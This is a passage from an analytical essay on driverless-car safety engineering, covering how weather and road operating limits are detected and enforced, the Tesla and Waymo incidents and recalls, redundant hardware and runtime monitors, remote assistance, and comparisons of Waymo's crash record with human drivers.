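A weather limit works only if the car detects when the weather exceeds it. Otherwise the car keeps driving in the conditions the limit is meant to exclude. A car that detects the change in time still needs a safe way to hand over control or stop.

### How reliable detection has to be

In the weather example, bad weather makes up 5 per cent of hours, and the car then behaves hazardously 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. In other weather, the rate is 10⁻⁶. Suppose that the car fails to recognise a share m of the bad-weather hours and drives through them. Then:

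rate per hour driven = (0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × m × 2 × 10⁻⁴) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × m)

| Bad-weather hours the car fails to recognise | Hazardous behaviour per hour driven | Reduction compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11-fold |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10-fold |
| 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5-fold |
| 50% | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8-fold |
| All | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | None |

If the car misses 10 per cent of the bad weather, only about one driving hour in 200 is in bad weather, but those hours cause half of all hazardous behaviour, doubling its rate. To keep nearly the whole credit, the car has to recognise about 99 per cent of bad weather. The operating limit has moved much of the reliability demand from the driving software to the function that recognises the boundary, which needs its own strict safety requirement.

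This is usually still a good exchange, because recognising bad weather is easier to test than driving safely in it. In the example, a spell of bad weather begins about once every 40 hours. Recognising 299 spells without a miss would support a detection rate of at least 99 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This would take about 12,000 hours, compared with 3 million hours to confirm the fair-weather rate. The spells must be separate, because the manufacturer would learn little more from 299 cars recognising the same storm than from one.

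Detection also has to be quick. If each spell of bad weather lasts two hours and the car recognises every one 12 minutes late, it drives through 10 per cent of the bad weather, the same share as if it missed one spell in ten and recognised the rest immediately.

The calculation assumes that the bad-weather hours the car fails to detect are as dangerous as the others. They may be less dangerous, since thin fog is probably harder to recognise than thick fog, or more dangerous, if whatever stops the car from detecting the weather also stops it from detecting pedestrians. If the undetected hours are five times as dangerous as the average bad-weather hour, missing 10 per cent raises the overall rate to 6.2 × 10⁻⁶.

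A more sensitive detector misses less bad weather but gives more false alarms. If 95 per cent of hours are fair and the detector mistakes 5 per cent of those for bad ones, false alarms take up 4.75 per cent of all hours, almost as much as the bad weather. Many of them will end in an unnecessary stop or takeover request.

### Ways to enforce a limit

Manufacturers can enforce operating limits in several ways, which fail under different conditions:

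| Method | Works well for | Can fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the driver | Conditions that a driver easily recognises | The driver forgets or ignores them |
| Geofencing | Fixed areas and types of road | The map is out of date |
| Forecasts and official warnings | Large storms | Conditions change suddenly or locally |
| Onboard sensing | Conditions around the car | The conditions degrade the sensors |
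| Narrowing the limits during the trip | Gradual loss of sensor range or grip | The car overestimates what it can still do |

Geofencing can exclude a whole type of road almost immediately. In November 2026, three driverless cars operated by Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company suspended commercial freeway rides in every city that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

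A closed lane on an otherwise permitted road is much harder to exclude, because the boundary moves whenever workers move the cones. Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because some had entered closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). City streets have the same problem. In Denver, a Waymo car drove into a farmers market after treating a moved road-closure sign as the edge of the road, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*.

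Forecasts and warnings let a company act before its cars encounter bad weather. On Christmas Day 2025, for example, Waymo paused its San Francisco Bay Area service because of an official flash flood warning, as Futurism's *Christmas Break* reports. A warning covers a wide area, so the company also stops serving many streets that stay dry.

A car can also narrow its own limits during a trip, for instance after a sensor degrades. Suppose that it takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second:

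stopping distance = v + v² ÷ 16

If an automated car's sensors reliably recognise an obstacle 100 metres ahead, the car can drive at up to 118 km/h and still stop in time. If fog cuts that range to 40 metres, the highest safe speed falls to 67 km/h, or 56 km/h if a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s². The car can then slow down, leave the motorway and perhaps finish the trip on slower roads.

To do this, the car needs an accurate estimate of how far its sensors can reach. If it uses a figure of 100 metres in the 40-metre fog and drives at 118 km/h on a dry road, it will hit a stationary obstacle at about 112 km/h. Detecting no obstacles does not prove that the range is good, because the road may be empty or the fog may be hiding something. The car can check its range by looking for objects that should be there. If it detects a road sign on the map only from 40 metres away, the range is probably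 about 40 metres.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling on Autopilot at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned across the highway. Neither the car nor its driver, Joshua Brown, braked. The car went under the trailer, killing Brown.

Tesla designed Autopilot for limited-access highways, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps. The road near Williston had ordinary junctions, but the car let Brown use Autopilot there anyway. In 2017 the NTSB blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention. It also found that Tesla's design had contributed by letting drivers disengage for long periods and use the system against the company's guidance. The board advised Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for.

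Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable to use. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver, Jeremy Banner. The NTSB then repeated its advice.

Tesla's position is consistent with the automation levels, since a Level 2 driver remains responsible for the driving. But it relies on the driver both to supervise the car and to enforce the operating limit, and these two safeguards tend to fail together. A driver who isn't watching for crossing trucks probably isn't checking whether the road is suitable for Autopilot either. Enforcing the limit with a map would not depend on the driver's attention, and road type is one of the easiest limits to enforce this way. The 2023 Autopilot recall added checks on drivers who used the system away from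 controlled-access highways, but it did not confine the system to them.

### Tesla's software in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on a function that should recognise when the cameras are working poorly and alert the driver, because a map cannot show when the sun will dazzle a camera. Tesla developed the function when it began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021.

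The US road safety agency, NHTSA, began investigating this function in October 2024 after reports of four crashes, and the investigation now covers nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that the agency escalated the investigation because, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system either did not recognise common conditions such as glare or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's files revealed more crashes of this kind, in which the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same poor visibility seems to have made both the driving software and the function that should have reported the problem fail, which is the dangerous dependence in the weather example.

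Tesla began developing an update to the function in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

These crashes can't show how often the function fails, because they exclude cases where a timely alert prevented a crash. However, NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

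In July 2026 NHTSA requested figures that could give a better answer. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how often two versions of the function correctly recognised poor visibility, missed it or gave a false alarm. It also asks how much time passed between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the system switching off.

The letter also asks why Tesla made the alert less noticeable in 2024 by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. It asks whether the changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking increased the number of missed detections.

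A supervising driver needs an alert because, although fog is easy to see, the driver cannot see how badly glare is affecting a camera, and the car may keep driving normally until it reaches something it has not detected. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions were impairing the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. Tesla's publicity may add to the confusion. The letter quotes a company post saying the software "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying it can operate in all conditions.

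Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing.

### The Waymo floods

Waymo's driverless cars have no driver to alert, so the company has to enforce the limits itself. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, as WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports. Another empty Waymo car had to be rescued from high water in the city on 4 April.

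The software detected the boundary but did not respond safely. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* also reports two flash flood warnings in the San Antonio area that day, but such warnings keep cars off flooded roads only if the company has a rule for responding to them.

Waymo recalled all 3,791 driverless vehicles covered by the filing. As an interim remedy, it narrowed their operating limits, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Because Waymo owns the cars, it could apply the restrictions to all of them on the day of the accident. A manufacturer that had sold the cars to the public might have waited months for every owner to install an update. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, describes the permanent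 fix as still under development.

On 20 May, a month after the interim remedy, an empty Waymo car entered floodwater in Atlanta, Georgia, and stopped there for about an hour (Quartz, 2026). Waymo told CBS News that the storm had flooded the street before the National Weather Service issued any warning or advisory (*Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that Waymo's internal triggers had not taken effect either.

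The two accidents expose different weaknesses. In San Antonio, official warnings were available and the car detected the water, but it drove in anyway. In Atlanta, the rain came too fast for restrictions based on warnings, so only the car's own sensors and software could have kept it out of the water. Roads can also flood without rain, for example when a water main bursts. When the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked how a car would respond to that, Waymo did not answer the question.

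Waymo suspended its Atlanta service and, as more storms approached, extended the pause to Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Atlanta service resumed after about a week, according to the Witherite Law Group, a law firm. Waymo did not reopen in San Antonio until September, when it introduced faster weather alerts and software that was better at detecting floodwater, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). By October the company considered the problems fixed and opened the service to all riders in the city, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

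On 18 November, San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of its cars on the road, but at least five still got stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). It then suspended service until the next day.

When forecasters predicted more storms five days later, Waymo closed its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. without waiting for the streets to flood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Closing in advance is the most dependable way to enforce a weather limit, because the cars never have to detect a flood or find somewhere safe to stop. It also causes the greatest loss of service, and it would not have helped in Atlanta, where the flood came before the warning.

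### When stopping is dangerous

After a car detects danger, it still needs somewhere safe to go. During the Atlanta storm, a Waymo carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. After a company employee reversed it out, the car drove into water twice more. The commute, which normally takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours.

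Stopping in the road avoids deep water only if the car stops early enough and the water does not rise. The stopped car is also an obstacle. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that one Waymo in San Francisco stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, and other drivers had to go around it. FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas* reports that a Waymo in Austin briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting.

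In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard that any stop has to meet. Smith gives the example of cars that stopped in intersections and active traffic lanes. Under such a standard, a manufacturer could not count every stationary car as a successful fallback.

Stops are more dangerous when many happen at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 500 has to stop in traffic once every 1,000 hours, for half an hour. If the stops are independent, two or more cars are stopped together less than 3 per cent of the time. Now suppose only storms cause stops, and a storm arrives every 100 hours and stops one car in ten. Each car still averages one stop per 1,000 hours, but 50 cars stop at the same time. Ten recovery crews, each taking half an hour per car, would need two and a half hours to clear them.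 An ambulance may not find a way past a dozen blocked junctions, though it can usually get around one.

A storm is thus a common cause failure for the whole fleet, because the cars are in the same weather, run the same software and rely on the same recovery staff. An average rate of stops per car-hour does not show whether the stops happen at the same time, so a safety analysis also needs a limit on how many cars may be stationary at once.

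A power cut can have the same effect. In December 2025, one left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to TaxiPoint. But a surge in confirmation checks slowed them down. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other cars to swerve. The procedure for a single dark signal worked thousands of times but performed badly when a large part of the city lost power.

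### Expanding into winter weather

Driverless taxi companies began mostly in places with mild winters. Kara Kockelman, an engineering professor quoted by Texas Public Radio, says milder weather may have played a part in the expansion to San Antonio, but she puts more weight on the state's permissive rules and the city's size. Tesla's driverless taxis run only in Texas and Florida, and Waymo's northernmost service area is Denver.

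A bad-weather detector that is good enough in one city may be inadequate in another, even if the car and its limits stay the same. Suppose that the car from the weather example, which misses 10 per cent of bad weather, moves from Phoenix to Denver, and the share of hours with bad weather rises from 5 to 20 per cent. Its rate of hazardous behaviour rises from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour driven. To return to the old rate, it would have to miss only about 2 per cent of the bad weather.

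Waymo can exclude snow from the permitted conditions and stop the service whenever it falls, or it can try to show that its cars drive safely in snow. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) makes the company's case for the second option. Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It also tests loss of grip on closed courses and simulates rare snowstorms. The cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, and use heating and automatic cleaning to keep the sensors clear. When a car detects less grip, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking, and it can share its measurements with other cars in the city.

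This is a sensible development programme, but the post gives no failure rate in snow, and the mileage is too small to establish a low one. A total of 50,000 miles at an average of 25 mph would be 2,000 hours. Even without any hazardous behaviour, that would show only that the rate in snow was below 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, at 95 per cent confidence.

How much more snowy driving is needed depends on how common snow is. If snow makes up 5 per cent of driving hours and is allowed to add 10⁻⁶ hazardous behaviours per hour to the average, the limit in snow is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Showing that the car meets this limit would take about 150,000 failure-free hours of snowy driving, 75 times as many as in the example. The company's 100 million driverless miles elsewhere are useful evidence about hardware faults and ordinary traffic, but they provide little evidence about driving on ice.

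Waymo opened to the public in Denver in September 2026, with 60 cars covering 50 square miles. In late November it was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times. Colorado law did not require an independent review of the evidence before the launch. Waymo ticked a box certifying that its technology was safe, and no public official assessed the claim, according to Denver7. Police had responded to four minor crashes involving Waymo cars since the company began driving in the city, none of them Waymo's fault. That is a good start, but the cars cannot have driven enough miles in snow to show how they handle it.

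If Waymo keeps snow outside the limits for now, forecasts should help more than they did with Atlanta's flood, because forecasters can often predict snowstorms a day or more ahead. Deciding when to resume is harder, because ice can stay on a shaded street for days after the sky clears. If the limit is based on the weather alone, the cars may return too soon. Waymo says its software can distinguish snow, slush and ice from normal road surface, but it has not said how often the software gets this wrong.

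## Driverless operation: what replaces the human fallback

A driverless car can blow a tyre or lose its headlights on a clear day, well within its permitted operating conditions. When manufacturers graded the brakes, steering and lights of ordinary cars, they counted on the driver to handle such faults. If a company turns the same model into a driverless taxi with the same parts, there is no longer a driver to do this. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) uses the term "implicit controllability pitfall" for the mistake of still relying on the old grades in the taxi's safety argument.

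### Faults that drivers handle

Koopman, Kane and Black list ways drivers respond to faults, including some faults that they had experienced themselves. Drivers press harder on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails, and pump the pedal when the anti-lock system times out on a slippery road. They keep control after a tyre bursts. They steer with a shattered windscreen, or stop by starlight after the lights fail at speed. If the car accelerates by itself, they try to limit the effects.

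Developers who start from the task of driving in traffic could easily overlook all of these, and even if they don't, the car may lack the means to respond. When brake assistance fails, a driver can still brake by pushing the pedal harder. An automated system may brake by sending a command to the same unit that provides the assistance, so the same fault could leave a driverless car with no brakes.

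A company that adds a self-driving system to another manufacturer's car may not have access to the original safety analysis, and would then have to guess which faults the driver was supposed to handle. Koopman, Kane and Black recommend that the company analyse the car's components for such faults and assume that any defect reported in comparable production cars can happen in its own. Reported defects include brakes that respond late and a drivetrain that signals the opposite of the car's direction of travel.

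### Rating every fault as uncontrollable

The simplest remedy is to rate every fault C3 and forgo the reduction of one or two ASIL grades that a driver's control could justify. Headlights that fail at speed on an unlit road, for example, are rated C2 with a driver. If the situation is rated S3 and E3, the fault is ASIL B with a driver and ASIL C without one.

Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, object that this penalises suppliers whose parts have nothing to do with the automation. The headlights work and fail exactly as before, but their supplier has to meet stricter requirements and may be unable to reuse an existing design. Manufacturers can avoid this only by classifying risk in another way, which would not conform to the standard. Shah and Ibarra therefore suggest updating the definition of controllability to cover cars without a driver, provided that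 the new definition does not allow risks that the old one excluded.

C3 can also be wrong. A car with lidar measures distances in the dark, so it may cope with failed headlights better than a person would, although other road users still need to see it.

### Counting the automated system as a driver

A new definition could count the automated system's own reactions, as Putze and colleagues propose for ISO 21448.

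The difficulty is that a driver does not run on the car's battery. A drop in voltage can weaken the brakes and shut down the driving computer at the same moment. Suppose that a share s of brake faults also disables the automation, and that the automation mishandles a share m of the rest. Then:

share of faults not controlled = s + (1 − s) × m

| Brake faults that also disable the automation | Faults not controlled, if m is 1% | Class |
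|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | C1 |
| 5% | 6% | C2 |
| 10% | 10.9% | C3 |

If one fault in ten also disables an automated system, the system gets no credit for handling 99 per cent of the other faults.

ISO 26262 already has a stricter way to give credit for a backup inside the car. Under ASIL decomposition, a manufacturer can split an ASIL D requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to ASIL B, but only after showing that they are sufficiently independent. Counting the automation as controllability could also lower the brakes' requirement from ASIL D to ASIL B, but without requiring proof of independence or an ASIL for the automation. To be as safe as the existing rule, a new definition of controllability would have to require both.

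The proposal is weakest for the errors that ISO 21448 covers, because these often start in the automated system. If the software has overlooked a pedestrian, a safety analysis cannot credit it with braking in time. The credit would have to go to a separate system, such as an emergency brake with its own sensors.

### Redundant hardware

Driverless cars carry backup systems for failures that a human driver would otherwise have to handle. Waymo's 2021 safety report describes a second braking system, steering motors with separate controllers and power supplies, and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails.

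A Level 3 car needs similar backups, but only until the driver takes over or the car stops. A driverless car might have to drive for two minutes to get off a long bridge. With the earlier example's figures, in which the main steering fails once in 100,000 hours and the backup once in 1,000, the rate of losing both is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ × (120 ÷ 3,600) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is still far below the ASIL D hardware target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the longer drive matters little. Common cause failures matter much more. Reliability engineers often estimate them with a beta factor, the share of one unit's failures that also disable its backup, and commonly assume 1 to 10 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, the car loses all steering 10⁻⁷ times per hour, about 300 times the calculated rate and ten times the target. The manufacturer has to get the factor below 0.1 per cent to meet the target. Separate wiring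 and power supplies help reduce it, but a more reliable backup motor hardly helps.

### Monitors with a simpler backup controller

A second computer that runs the same software will make the same bad decision as the first. Engineers can instead add a simpler program that can overrule the main one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a monitor that checks the machine's state and the main controller's commands. If a command would lead to a state from which a backup controller could no longer keep the machine safe, the backup takes over.

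The monitor has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor's boundary is therefore the last point at which the backup controller can stop the car.

In May 2016, such a system saved a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover but could not take control. The automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

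A monitor is attractive for driverless cars mainly because it allows the main controller to be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify fully. Developers can also update the controller without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues do not regard a monitor as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. The monitor's guarantee also holds only as far as its model matches reality.

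The hard part of monitoring a car on a street is detecting what is there. The F-16's system can compare the aircraft's path with a stored map because terrain is fixed, but a car's monitor has to detect pedestrians. If it relies on the main controller's cameras and software, it will miss the same pedestrians the controller misses. A monitor with its own simple sensor avoids this but may brake for harmless objects. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a tenth of a second needs about 13 metres to stop. Setting the monitor to brake at 30 metres for extra safety would cause many needless stops in city traffic.

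### Automatic stopping and the Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but hit her, and stopped with her underneath. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car then drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her and injuring her severely.

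Pulling over after a minor collision is a reasonable rule, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. But the rule depends on knowing what kind of collision has occurred. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate the crash, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. Such a check is another thing people do after a fault or a crash that is easy to miss in a safety analysis.

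Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars so that they would stay in place after such a crash. It estimated that, without the fix, a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver, so the expected number of such crashes was between 0.05 and 0.5. Road experience was therefore unlikely to reveal the error before it hurt someone. To find it earlier, engineers would have had to anticipate a person under the car and test for that case.

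California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise had not clearly told regulators about the dragging, and it later admitted to filing a false report with the federal government. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Remote advice

People outside the car can still help over a network. Most only give advice (remote assistance), but some can also steer, brake or accelerate in real time, which SAE International calls remote driving.

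Aurora lets specialists advise its driverless trucks, but nothing more. A truck that comes to an unusual road closure can ask a specialist about it, but it acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that the truck must remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. The truck therefore has to meet its safety target without any credit for the specialist, whose advice only helps it finish the trip. As a result, the safety argument doesn't depend on quick answers or a working connection.

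The ability to reject a remote assistant's advice does not protect a driverless car from wrong answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies that described their remote operations to the senator said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. However, US accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can easily reject a suggestion to drive into a parked truck it has detected, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer when it asked for help because it could not interpret the scene.

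The added risk is:

rate of harm from advice = requests per hour × P(wrong answer) × P(car follows it) × P(harm)

Suppose a car requests help once an hour and one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Suppose also that the car follows half of the wrong answers, and that one in 10,000 of those it follows leads to a severe injury. Wrong advice would then cause 5 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour, five times the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁸ used in the earlier examples. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures, because none of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars receive help.

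### Remote driving and delay

Network delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice, because a remote driver has to react in time. According to the senator's report, average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff in the Philippines. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

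Suppose the delay is 250 milliseconds each way and the remote driver takes one second to react. The car then travels for 1.5 seconds before it starts to brake, covering 20 metres at 30 mph but less than 7 metres at 10 mph. A low speed limit therefore makes up for much of the delay. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, but the company gave no figures for delay.

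Low speed makes collisions milder but doesn't prevent them. Tesla has reported five collisions that happened after a remote operator took control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026). One car climbed a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, and another hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. Remote operators take over when a car is already stuck in an awkward place, so some minor collisions are likely. Nobody can work out a collision rate without knowing how often operators drive.

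Waymo said in February that it had not used remote driving. It allowed an exception for moving a blocked car out of a traffic lane, at up to 2 mph with the steering fixed, but said it had used this only in training. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only a US-based team that responds to crashes and other incidents may move a stopped car.

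### Lost connections

Companies sometimes present remote driving as a way to extend a car's operational design domain, the conditions its automated system was designed for. For example, a car that can't handle roadworks calls a remote driver, who takes it through. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider what happens if the connection fails halfway. The remote driver can no longer stop the car, and nobody can rely on the automated system to stop it safely, because it is outside its design domain. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that another car runs into it.

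A second network connection helps, but it cannot guarantee service, because coverage depends on phone masts and network traffic that the manufacturer doesn't control. Braking in a straight line whenever the connection drops could be unsafe, as several of the same researchers had concluded from an earlier simulation of a city street with another vehicle following.

Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote driving only where the car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, using a separate, dedicated system. This system only has to handle the roadworks well enough to stop there safely, which is easier than driving through them. The safety argument then does not depend on the connection. But the car still needs sensors and software that work in conditions its main system cannot handle, so remote driving saves less engineering work than it first appears to.

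### Many cars per operator

A remote assistant serves dozens of cars, whereas a driver in the car supervises only one. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), or one for every 43 cars. If all the cars are in service, each car can get help for at most 2.3 per cent of the time on average. For comparison, Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

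A team large enough for the average number of requests may be too small when many cars need help at once. Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars asks once every 40 minutes, they make 75 requests a minute and wait very little. If a power cut then affects 800 of the cars, and each asks once every four minutes, those cars alone make 200 requests a minute, and the queue grows until many of them stop. Something similar happened to Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025, when dark traffic signals led to a surge of confirmation checks.

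A company that claimed safety credit for remote assistants would therefore have to show that enough of them would be free even during the worst city-wide event.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough to measure how well all these replacements work together. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

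| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's own count but do not include uncertainty in the human figure. They narrow as the distance grows. For injuries in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, Waymo reported a 96 per cent reduction after 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent. After 271.3 million miles, the reduction is still 96 per cent, with an interval of about 94 to 98 per cent.

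Results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance. A fleet with the same serious-crash rate as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

The smallest reduction in injuries, 48 per cent, was for front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of these, another driver probably ran into a Waymo from behind. In Denver in August, a driver hit a stopped vehicle and pushed it into a Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that both human drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason. Waymo said the car had stopped for a pedestrian, and police cited the driver who was following too closely. A car that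 brakes more often than people expect can add to such crashes without being legally at fault.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own comparison using earlier data, from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers. Allowing for chance in the 64 crashes gives an interval of about 59 to 75 per cent for this reduction. Waymo also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own result.

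This is strong evidence that driverless cars can be safer than average drivers without a person on board to take over. But it covers the whole service, including remote assistants and limits on where and in what weather the cars drive, so it doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes.

### Matching the human benchmark

The comparison is only as accurate as the human benchmark, which varies widely by location. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo had compared its San Francisco rate of 0.67 with the Phoenix benchmark, the reduction would have been 66 per cent instead of 90. Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes.

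Human and driverless crash rates must also count the same thing. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes, which involved 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles driven, that is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make Waymo's cars look about 1.7 times as bad relative to human drivers as they are.

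Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises its estimate of human injury crashes to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The 32 per cent is a national estimate that may not fit each city, but the reduction is large even without the correction.

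Road types and weather are harder to match. The benchmark leaves out freeways, so little can be inferred from the results about freeway driving. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much driving in snow. Waymo sometimes suspends service in storms, as it did after its cars got stuck in floods, while the human figures include driving in storms. These suspensions probably have little effect on the comparison. If human drivers did 5 per cent of their miles in bad weather and crashed twice as often per mile in it, removing those miles would lower the benchmark crash rate by about 5 per cent.

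Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. But neither study compares Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel.

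### Tesla's record and staff on board

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an employee on board as a safety monitor. Tesla reported 14 crashes in the service's first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). A monitor who can intervene brings back human supervision and its weaknesses, so the crash count does not measure how the car performs alone.

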